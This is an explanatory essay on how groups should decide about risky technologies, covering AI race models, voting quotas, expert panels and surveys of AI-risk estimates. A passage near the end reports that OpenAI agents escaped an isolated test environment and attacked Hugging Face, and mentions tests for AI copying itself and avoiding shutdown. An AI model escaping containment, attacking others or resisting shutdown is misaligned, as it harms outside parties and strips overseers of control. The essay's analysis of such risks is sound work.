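A free driver gets the result it wants, but rivals in a race can all end up worse off. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

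Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures hostility. If *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* increases its chance of finishing first by *ε*/*μ*. Finishing first is worth *se* more than letting a rival do so, which makes the expected gain *εse*/*μ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal, at

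*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or take full precautions if this is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three to a race with *μ* = 2, in which the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as abandoning safety altogether.

| Teams | Hostility | Chance of disaster if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If all capabilities are public |
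|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous, and so do extra teams in most situations. Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities also makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

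Extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 5 and hostility of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

In the table's worst case without information, five hostile teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives each an 8% chance of building a working AI. Each would have a 20% chance if all five took full precautions, so they should welcome a rule that forced them all to be careful, unlike the ten owners in the earlier example, who would vote against one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and agreeing on common aims. Their numbers depend on the assumptions that precautions always slow a team down and that only the first to finish matters.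 They also count only the teams' own gains and losses, although a disaster would harm people outside the race.

### The same odds, different limits

People who are not rivals can also want different things, because some will accept more danger than others for the same benefit. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers how long society should run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity.

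Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. The 1% risk from another year with the AI therefore costs them 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6), while the gain is 10%. But as people get richer, extra consumption means less to them and they value staying alive more. They should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

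How long society should run the AI depends on people's risk aversion, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. If *γ* = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and it is best to run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* = 2, well-being can't rise above a fixed limit, however rich people become. It is then best to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If *γ* = 3, it is best to stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

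If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, the loss is 12% from the start and nobody with these values should run the AI. The break-even risk for an average American today is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. It is higher for the poor, who gain more from extra consumption. With *γ* = 2, Jones's formula implies a break-even risk of 4% a year for someone who consumes half the American average and only about 0.8% for someone who consumes twice the average, so the two could vote on opposite sides even if they believe the same forecast.

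Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. He also finds an important exception, which is that even cautious people might accept a large risk if AI helped people live longer, because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, don't become less valuable as people get richer.

His model treats extinction as the sum of everyone's separate losses. People who are catastrophe-averse think a catastrophe should count for more than the sum of its separate losses. They would rather have a hundred accidents that each kill one person than one accident that kills a hundred. Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed studies of such choices in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017) and found more evidence against this preference than for it. They also point out that catastrophe aversion can conflict with a concern for equality, since people who all face the same fate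 are at least equal. The public may therefore not want extra protection from disasters just because many people would die at once. Human extinction might still be different, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

### Paying the minority to abstain

If the majority loses more than the minority gains, the majority can afford to pay the minority to stop. Each of the ten owners needs about 1.9 to give up the technology, or about 19 in total. If each of the ninety others paid 0.25, every owner would receive 2.25, and all hundred people would be better off than if the technology went ahead. No such deal is possible once the extra profit exceeds about 10 per owner, because the owners would then want more than the ninety would pay.

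In *Governing Climate Geoengineering* (2023), Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues added such payments to the Bologna game. In one version, any team could offer tokens to any other team for producing a certain amount. In a second version, only the teams that wanted less could make offers. They chose from two payment amounts and two production levels, and the payment went to both teams that wanted 10, provided both complied. The computer enforced every deal.

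| Groups of six teams | Average total production | Average group earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| No payments | 9.8 | 586 |
| Free offers | 9.5 | 605 |
| Structured offers | 8.2 | 633 |
| Best possible | 6 | 716 |

Only the structured version made a statistically significant difference. Participants made plenty of offers, but many were too low. In groups of two teams, only 28% of the free offers to the team that wanted more would have left it better off, compared with 79% of the structured ones. Recipients also turned down some offers that would have benefited them.

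Groups of six also had to coordinate their payments. Cutting the total from 10 to 6 cost the two highest teams 64 tokens, after allowing for what they saved on production. Each of the other four gained at most 40, so any of them would have lost tokens by paying alone. Any two could have paid together, but the other two would then have benefited for free. With free offers, the payers also had to decide whom to pay. In more than a third of the rounds with at least two offers to the highest teams, all the offers went to one of them, leaving the other free to produce more. The teams could not talk to each other, and Ghidoni and colleagues note that people in bargaining experiments usually reach efficient deals when they can talk freely. Real negotiators can talk, but they may also face many more parties and secret offers.

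Payments also reward anyone who can make a credible threat. The ninety would pay as much as 90 to stop a project that the owners would abandon for 19, so the owners could demand far more than they stood to lose. In the game, a team with an ideal of 2 had to offer at least 25 tokens to restrain a partner that wanted 6, and 49 if the partner wanted 10. The teams knew each other's ideals, so they could not bluff. Outside the game, a government or company could exaggerate how much it wanted to go ahead, or start preparing to use a technology it would never have used, to collect the payment. Each new claimant would have to be paid, because any one of them could expose everyone to the risk by going ahead.

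The majority could try to prevent this by fixing the list of recipients in advance, or by paying only those who permanently gave up the ability to act. Giving up the ability permanently is easier when it depends on equipment that inspectors can watch being dismantled, such as a fleet of specially built aircraft. A laboratory that sells its equipment still knows how to use the technology, so it can ask for another payment later.

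## How large a majority should be required?

A majority that can't pay the minority not to use a technology may try to outvote them. Suppose that a group will vote once on whether to use the technology, and that everyone will obey the result. The group still has to choose a quota, the number of votes needed to approve use, which could be anything from one vote to unanimity.

### Two options or three

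A vote between proceeding and refraining avoids the best-known problem in social choice theory. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The group must prefer one option to another if every member does, its ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two, and no single member's preferences may always decide the group's. With only two options, the group's ranking cannot be inconsistent, and simple majority voting meets all three conditions.

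In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May showed that simple majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four attractive conditions, which Goodin and List set out in *Special Majorities Rationalized* (2003). The rule must give a result for every combination of votes, treat all voters alike, and treat both options alike. The fourth condition is that a voter who switches to an option must never hurt its chances, and must break a tie in its favour. Since voters count equally, only the totals matter, and since the options count equally, an even split must be a tie. One more vote then breaks the tie, and further votes for the same side can't reverse the result. Requiring a supermajority to proceed treats the options unequally, so anyone who proposes it has to explain why refraining deserves the advantage.

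Adding a third option, such as a delay or a limited trial, brings Arrow's problem back. Suppose a hundred voters rank the options as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Proceed | Trial | Refrain |
| 33 | Trial | Refrain | Proceed |
| 32 | Refrain | Proceed | Trial |

The 32 might think a trial carries the full risk for little of the benefit, as the first atomic test would have if it could have ignited the atmosphere. A majority of 67 prefers proceeding to a trial, 68 prefer a trial to refraining, and 65 prefer refraining to proceeding. The French philosopher Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The option that enters the voting last wins, which gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the group first votes between proceeding and a trial, proceeding wins and then loses to refraining. If it first votes between a trial and refraining,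 the trial wins and then loses to proceeding.

No cycle can arise if everyone sees the trial as a middle option, so that nobody ranks it last. Weitzman's vote on cooling avoids cycles in the same way, because the levels lie on a line and each person prefers those closer to their ideal. A quota above two thirds also prevents a cycle among three options, because each voter can agree with at most two of its three steps. With a quota of 70, however, no option in the table can replace any other, so the group keeps the status quo.

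### Votes as evidence

If members want the same thing and disagree only about the facts, each vote is evidence about whether the technology is safe. Suppose eleven experts each judge this correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A simple majority will be right 92% of the time, and a majority of 101 such experts will almost never be wrong. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) notes that Condorcet used this result, known as his jury theorem, to argue for letting more people take part in decisions. But if members are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable. If each of the eleven were right only 40% of the time, a majority would be right 25% of the time.

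Simple majority voting treats both mistakes as equally bad. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, worked out the best quota when they are not. Let *p* be each member's accuracy and *n* the number of members. Each vote for safety multiplies the odds that the technology is safe by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote against divides them by the same amount. If safety and danger were equally likely to begin with, *k* votes in favour leave odds of

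(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*k* − *n*) to 1.

The group should approve if these odds exceed the cost of a wrongful approval divided by the cost of a wrongful refusal. With the numbers from the first example, a wrongful approval costs 99 and a wrongful refusal costs 1, so eleven members with 70% accuracy should approve if

(0.7/0.3)^(2*k* − 11) > 99.

Approval should require nine of the eleven votes. An eight-to-three vote in favor leaves a 1.4% chance of catastrophe (odds of 69 to 1 against), which is above the break-even probability of 1%, while a nine-to-two vote leaves a 0.3% chance (377 to 1 against).

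| Votes needed, out of 11 | Dangerous technology approved | Safe technology refused | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8% | 8% | 3.91 |
| 7 | 2.2% | 21% | 1.18 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 43% | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.06% | 69% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 89% | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.0002% | 98% | 0.49 |

A higher quota always reduces wrongful approvals, as List confirms in *What is special about the proportion?* But the best quota here still rejects more than two thirds of safe technologies, and its average loss is only a little lower than the 0.50 that results from rejecting everything.

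The required majority depends on how accurate the members are assumed to be and how likely a catastrophe seems before they vote. If members were right 80% of the time, eight votes would be enough, and at 90% seven would do. At 60%, even a unanimous vote would give odds of only 86 to 1 that the technology is safe, so the panel could never justify approval. The quota of nine also assumes that the initial risk of catastrophe is 50%. If that risk were 10%, the quota would fall to seven, and at 1% it would be a simple majority. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, points out that the initial risk and the harm from a wrong decision affect only the threshold. People who disagree about them can therefore still agree on how much each vote should count, and debate the quota separately.

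The best quota also depends on the size of the group. What matters is the margin between the two sides, and a hundred members with 70% accuracy would need only 53 votes to 47. As a share of the votes, Nitzan and Paroush's quota for the example is

½ × (1 + ln 99 / (*n* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)))),

which falls towards one half as *n* grows. A fixed rule of three quarters would suit the panel of eleven, where it also takes nine votes, but it would be much too strict for a panel of a hundred.

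Experts may also be better at recognizing safe technologies than dangerous ones, particularly if the danger is hidden. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, extended the result to cover this. Suppose the eleven are right 90% of the time about safe technologies but only 50% of the time about dangerous ones, so that their average accuracy is still 70%. A vote for safety then multiplies the odds of safety by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), while a warning divides them by 5 (0.5/0.1). Ten votes to one give odds of 71 to 1, which is too low. Approval should then require unanimity, because these experts rarely call a safe technology dangerous, so even one warning should count heavily.

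### Experts who make the same mistake

All of these figures assume independent errors. If the eleven belong to three schools of thought, and members of each school always vote alike, there are only three independent judgements. The odds after a unanimous vote are then about 13 to 1 instead of 11,000 to 1. A unanimous vote is strong enough only if it includes at least six independent judgements.

When all the members of a group share the same evidence, that evidence limits how reliable their majority can be, however many members are added. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair and may draw the same wrong conclusion. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would expect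 the eleventh to acquit as well, because the evidence must be misleading. Under Condorcet's assumptions, you would learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

In this model, a larger jury gets better at interpreting the evidence, but it can't be more reliable than the evidence. Suppose a panel reviews a single safety report, and such reports are misleading 5% of the time. However many experts agree, the odds of safety can't exceed 19 to 1, which leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe. That chance falls below the break-even probability of 1% only if the reports are misleading less than 1% of the time. A second set of measurements from a separate source might make up the difference, but a higher quota or more reviewers can't. The physicists who predicted the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb had all relied on the same mistaken assumption about lithium, so a vote among them would probably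 not have exposed it.

### The cost of reaching agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a person would choose for a group with differing interests if she did not yet know what it would vote on. A low quota increases the expected harm to her from decisions that others impose, which Buchanan and Tullock call the external cost. A high quota increases the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision. The best quota minimizes the sum of the external cost and the cost of this time and bargaining.

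The external cost falls to zero under unanimity, because nobody can be overruled. But every voter's consent is then needed, and Buchanan and Tullock expected voters to be rewarded in proportion to "their stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness," much as the ten owners in the earlier example could hold out for a larger payment. Greater damage from a bad decision favours a higher quota, so a possible catastrophe would seem to call for a very high one.

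Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, objects that there may be no best quota in the middle. The usual diagram assumes that each additional vote reduces the external cost by less than the one before and is harder to obtain. Neither assumption has to hold. People who fear confiscation of their property may get little protection from any rule short of near-unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged. And the more people have agreed, the easier it may be to persuade the next. If both assumptions fail in these ways, the total cost is highest in the middle, and the best rule is either unanimity or no collective decision. Other cost curves make several quotas equally good, so the group needs some other way to choose between them. Someone who fears extinction might see it as such a case, since losing by 80 to 20 is no safer than losing by 60 to 40.

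In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let 17 groups of five people choose their own quotas. Each member started each round with $30 and lost between 10 and 50 cents for each unit of distance between her favourite point on a grid and the point the group chose. The group also paid between 50 cents and $2 for every vote the proposer collected. As Buchanan and Tullock would predict, people wanted higher quotas when distance was expensive and votes were cheap. They asked for an average of 3.66 votes out of five in those rounds, compared with 2.18 when distance was cheap and votes were expensive.

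No group chose unanimity, and groups earned more on average when they required fewer votes. But under the rules of the game, everyone got nothing if their group failed to agree, which happened in seven of the 153 rounds. By contrast, a group that fails to agree on using a risky technology may simply go on without it.

The traditional case for simple majority voting also starts with someone who doesn't know which side she will be on. Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor showed in 1969 that simple majority gives her the best chance of getting her way. Suppose five people are each equally likely to support or oppose a proposal. Under simple majority, each gets the result she wants 69% of the time, compared with 53% if the proposal needs unanimous support. A majority vote always satisfies the larger side, so no other rule can satisfy more people on average.

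In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) assume that nobody knows how likely people are to support future proposals, and look for rules under which at least one person can expect to get her way more than half the time, whatever those probabilities are. The only rules that guarantee this are majority rules that can't end in a tie, including ones that give some people more votes than others. A supermajority rule can fail this test. If nine people need six votes to pass a proposal, and each proposal has exactly five supporters, chosen at random, then every proposal fails and each person can expect to be disappointed five times out of nine.

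Rae and Taylor's argument assumes that losing is equally bad in either direction. If being forced to accept a technology harms an opponent 99 times as much as being denied it harms a supporter, approval does more good than harm only if more than 99% of people want it. This is Weitzman's formula for unequal harms, applied to a yes-or-no choice. The threshold is far stricter than the expert panel's nine votes out of eleven, even though wrongly approving is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting in both cases. It is stricter because these votes express conflicting interests, whose gains and losses add up, so it takes 99 winners to make up for one loser. The experts' votes are independent judgements, and the strength of their evidence multiplies, so a few extra votes can turn a doubtful case into a strong one. A group therefore can't settle on a quota until it knows whether its members disagree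 about the facts or want different things.

### Voters who think ahead

Unanimity may not be the safest rule for a dangerous technology, even though almost nothing dangerous is approved under it in the table for the expert panel. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that members vote for whatever they think is right, and under unanimity they may have good reason not to.

The standard analysis is Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 result, which also underlies the case of the fifteen scientists with a dangerous discovery. If approval must be unanimous, the vote of a member who sees a danger changes the outcome only when the other ten all vote to approve. If they are voting honestly, ten members have judged the technology safe and only she has judged it dangerous. The odds that it is safe are then about 2,050 to 1, so she should approve despite her own judgement. As with the scientists,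 this can't be stable if everyone does it, so members who see a danger vote to approve only some of the time.

How much damage this does depends on how much worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful refusal. If they are equally bad, members who see a danger vote to approve about 81% of the time. Unanimity is meant to prevent wrongful approvals, but the panel then approves 21% of dangerous technologies, compared with 8% under a simple majority. It also refuses 48% of safe ones, again compared with 8%. If a wrongful approval is 99 times as bad, members who see a danger vote to approve only about 20% of the time. The panel then approves about 0.01% of dangerous technologies, which is more than the 0.0002% under honest voting but still very few. So the paradox matters less for catastrophic risks, provided that members take the harm of a catastrophe as seriously as they should. However, the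 panel also refuses 95% of safe technologies, and enlarging it would not help. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that as a group grows, the errors disappear under any other fixed quota but not under unanimity.

A well-chosen quota removes the reason to vote strategically. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) shows that honest voting is rational only if no other quota would do better. With a quota of nine, a member's vote matters only when the others are split eight to two. She can then follow her own judgement, because the panel should approve the technology if she thinks it is safe, making the count nine to two, and refuse it if she sees a danger, making it eight to three. With a simple majority, her vote matters only when the others are split five to five. Even with her support, the odds that the technology is safe would be only 2.3 to 1, so she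 should vote against it even if she thinks it is safe. When members differ in ability, even the best quota may not be enough, because the weaker members can sometimes do more good by voting in a way that lets the strongest decide.

Experiments have found some of this behaviour. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), in *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, review a 2000 laboratory study of juries by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, in which participants were reluctant to use their vetoes and majority rule led to better decisions than unanimity. But the difference largely disappeared when participants could hold a trial vote first. Goeree and Yariv (2011) found much the same when people could chat before voting. Theory predicts this for people who share a goal, since they can pool what they know and then all vote the same way. An expert panel would normally talk before voting, so the laboratory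 results without discussion probably exaggerate the problem.

Breitmoser and Valasek also argue that unanimity can be the better rule when members have a personal stake in how they vote. An expert on a drug committee, for instance, may worry about being blamed for supporting a drug that turns out to have severe side effects. Under majority rule, she can vote against the drug to protect herself and hope that enough of the others vote for it. She may also exaggerate her confidence in the drug to persuade them. If approval has to be unanimous, she can't leave the responsibility to her colleagues, so she has no reason to mislead them.

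In one experiment, participants received a bonus for voting for a particular one of two options, whatever the group decided. Under majority rule, an estimated 20% to 26% of participants talked up the other option and then voted for the one that carried the bonus. Under unanimity, the estimate was zero. Participants were also more truthful under unanimity than under majority rule, paid more attention to one another's messages and more often reached the best decision.

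Whether a unanimity rule helps depends on which option members have a personal reason to avoid. It works here because it applies to that option. If members fear blame for approving a technology, approval should be unanimous. But members of a panel on a profitable or prestigious technology may be rewarded for approving it. Removing the reward would be safer than applying the same logic, which would require refusal to be unanimous and so allow a single member to let a catastrophe happen.

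### Permitting and forbidding

How well a quota protects people depends on what happens if the vote fails. Goodin and List show that no rule can at once give minorities a veto in both directions, treat the two options alike, and reach a decision whenever one side has more votes. An ordinary supermajority rule does not treat the options alike, while a symmetrical one, which requires the same large majority for either option, often reaches no decision. Goodin and List suggest that the lack of a decision can be acceptable for a mild drug. The state could license the drug if there is a 90% chance that it works, ban it if there is a 90% chance that it does more harm than good, and otherwise let shops sell it as a folk remedy. This compromise would not work for a technology that can cause a catastrophe as soon as one person uses it, because leaving it on sale is as dangerous as licensing it.

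The majority the expert panel should require depends heavily on the default. If the technology is forbidden unless the panel permits it, permission should take nine votes out of eleven. If it is permitted unless the panel forbids it, then by the same calculation three votes should be enough to forbid it, because the risk is too high when three experts warn against it. If the panel instead required nine votes to forbid, perhaps because a large majority seems cautious, it would fail to stop 69% of dangerous technologies. The average loss would rise from 0.37 to about 34, assuming someone always uses a permitted technology.

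The same reversal happens with the hundred decision-makers. If permission takes 82 votes, any nineteen opponents can stop the technology, but if a ban takes 82 votes, any nineteen supporters can block the ban, and one of them can then go ahead. The original ten optimists would be too few to block such a ban, but they could block one that needed 91 votes. The group could try to avoid this problem by first voting to forbid the technology by default, but if that change also takes 82 votes, the same nineteen supporters can block it.

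## How can a group act when its members disagree about the odds?

A vote records which side each member is on, but not how large she thinks the danger is. Suppose that ninety of the hundred decision-makers now put the probability of catastrophe at 0.05%, and the other ten put it at 15%. With the same benefit of 1 and loss of 99, the ninety each expect a gain of 0.95 from going ahead, and the ten each expect a loss of 14. A proposal to proceed would pass under any quota up to 90%. But the average of the hundred estimates is about 1.5%, above the break-even probability of 1%, so a group that acted on the average would refrain. Averaging is one of several methods of belief aggregation, which means combining several people's probabilities into one.

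### Facts, values and missing evidence

This time the ninety and the ten disagree only about how likely a catastrophe is. That is a question of fact, so evidence could in principle settle it, unlike the conflict of values in the earlier example, where the ten owners wanted something different from everyone else.

Most of the public argument over AI seems to be about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to extract the reasoning of optimists and pessimists who appeared on the Lex Fridman podcast. The two groups disagreed mainly about cause and effect and about what would happen, and less about morality. But the method captures only what guests said in public, and someone who profits from a technology has a reason to present a conflict of interest as a disagreement about risk.

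Evidence settles factual disputes most easily when the event happens often, and an unprecedented catastrophe has no such record. Suppose the hundred used the technology once and nothing went wrong. The optimists would have given that result a probability of 99.95% and the pessimists 85%, so it should shift the odds between the two views by a factor of only about 1.2. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) notes that experts often give their best guesses about an AI catastrophe because there is little empirical evidence on which to base estimates. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seems not unreasonable, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

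### How far apart the experts are

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for specialists and "superforecasters," people with strong records of predicting events, mostly short-term ones. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* In the example with a break-even probability of 1%, the superforecasters would go ahead and the experts would refrain.

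AI researchers gave higher figures in a survey that the research group AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher saw a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, and a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Answers also depended heavily on wording. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation.

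Some apparent disagreements come from asking about different events. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or sweeping damage to democracy or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* instead asked about an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In this survey, conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert's probability for 2030 was 0.08% if AI progressed slowly and 1% if it progressed rapidly.

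| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two experts may agree about how dangerous rapid AI progress would be but disagree about the overall risk because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Superforecasters are more optimistic about some risks, but not all. They see a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

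Some researchers at AI companies give much higher estimates of the chance of extinction. In interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative.

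A probability gives people a reason to act only when they compare it with the level of risk they will tolerate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts in a survey thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

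### Why talking may not close the gap

Aumann's 1976 theorem rules out disagreement between perfectly rational people, but only under strict conditions. It applies to two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence, and who each update correctly on private evidence. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

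The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin shows how this can happen in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). He imagines an urn in which few of the balls, say one in ten, are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. They then estimate the probability that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, so she says 10%. Someone who drew a black ball says 90%. If both say 10%, each can infer from the other's answer that the other also drew a white ball, so both change their answer to 100% without having to describe what they saw.

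This works because both know what is in the urn, whereas people in real disputes often start with different priors. Bostrom and colleagues add that people in these disputes may find it as hard to share honest estimates as to share the evidence itself. A company might understate a risk to avoid regulation, and a campaigner might overstate it to attract attention, so each side might discount what the other says.

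The Forecasting Research Institute tested how far discussion could narrow such a gap. In April and May 2023, it brought together eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven specialists who were concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions whose answers might change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

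| Group | At the start | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their estimates. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarize the other's case well. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. But the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. These differences are close to the different priors that Aumann's theorem assumes people don't have.

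The participants also looked for "cruxes," questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. In July 2026, according to SMARTmania, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, but this attack was different from the self-copying they had been asked about.

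The groups' estimates were closer over longer periods. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within a thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group at 40%. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so the study doesn't show how far apart experts usually are. But it suggests that a group facing a decision this year can't count on discussion to produce a single estimate.

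### Agreement for opposite reasons

If everyone agrees on the odds, there is a standard way to combine different values. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a society in which every person, and society as a whole, ranks risky options by expected utility. This is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

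*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ.

The theorem doesn't specify the weights. In the earlier case of the ten owners, where everyone put the risk at 2%, equal weights give a gain of 19 for the owners and a loss of 90 for the others, so the technology should not go ahead.

Combining members' probabilities and values into a group decision can fail when members disagree about the odds. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) looked for a way to combine members' probabilities into a group probability and, separately, their values into group values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose one option when everyone prefers another. The only rules for combining beliefs that meet these conditions are dictatorial, meaning that the group adopts one member's probabilities and ignores everyone else's.

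Choices that affect only one person show why disagreement about the odds is a problem for a group. Suppose one neighbour puts the chance of a flood at 10% and another puts it at 50%. If a decision affects only the first neighbour, the second doesn't mind what happens, so respecting both neighbours' preferences means acting as if the chance were 10%. For a decision that affects only the second, it means acting as if the chance were 50%. The group can't hold both probabilities at once, so it has to ignore one neighbour's preferences.

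Mongin proved related results in the 1990s and came to doubt the Pareto principle behind them, which requires society to prefer whatever all its members prefer. He doubted it because people can agree on an act for contradictory reasons, which he called spurious unanimity. In one of his examples, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life and are glad, while others value that way of life and expect it to survive. Mongin argues that this agreement gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge.

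*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker example of the problem, in which two gentlemen consider a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each therefore prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths, or about 83%. If both put their own chance at 90%, each expects a gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so both want the duel. Yet whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4. Society could prefer the duel only if it gave one man's utility more than five times the weight of the other's.

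The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two countries that agree to go to war because each expects to win. Two rival governments could similarly support an unrestricted race for a dangerous technology, each confident of winning and afraid of losing.

People can also support the same action for different reasons without contradicting each other. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If one of them feared extinction and another feared mass unemployment, both could be right, and each danger would add to the case for slowing down.

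### Which agreements should count

Gilboa and colleagues require society to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone also agrees on the probabilities. Society no longer has to count the duel as good, because the men disagree about who will win. The theorists claim only that the men's agreement can't justify the duel, not that the duel is wrong. Unlike the unrestricted condition, theirs allows society to combine both values and beliefs. Society's utility becomes a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probability becomes a weighted average of individual probabilities. With equal weights, the hundred would have to use the 1.5% figure and refrain.

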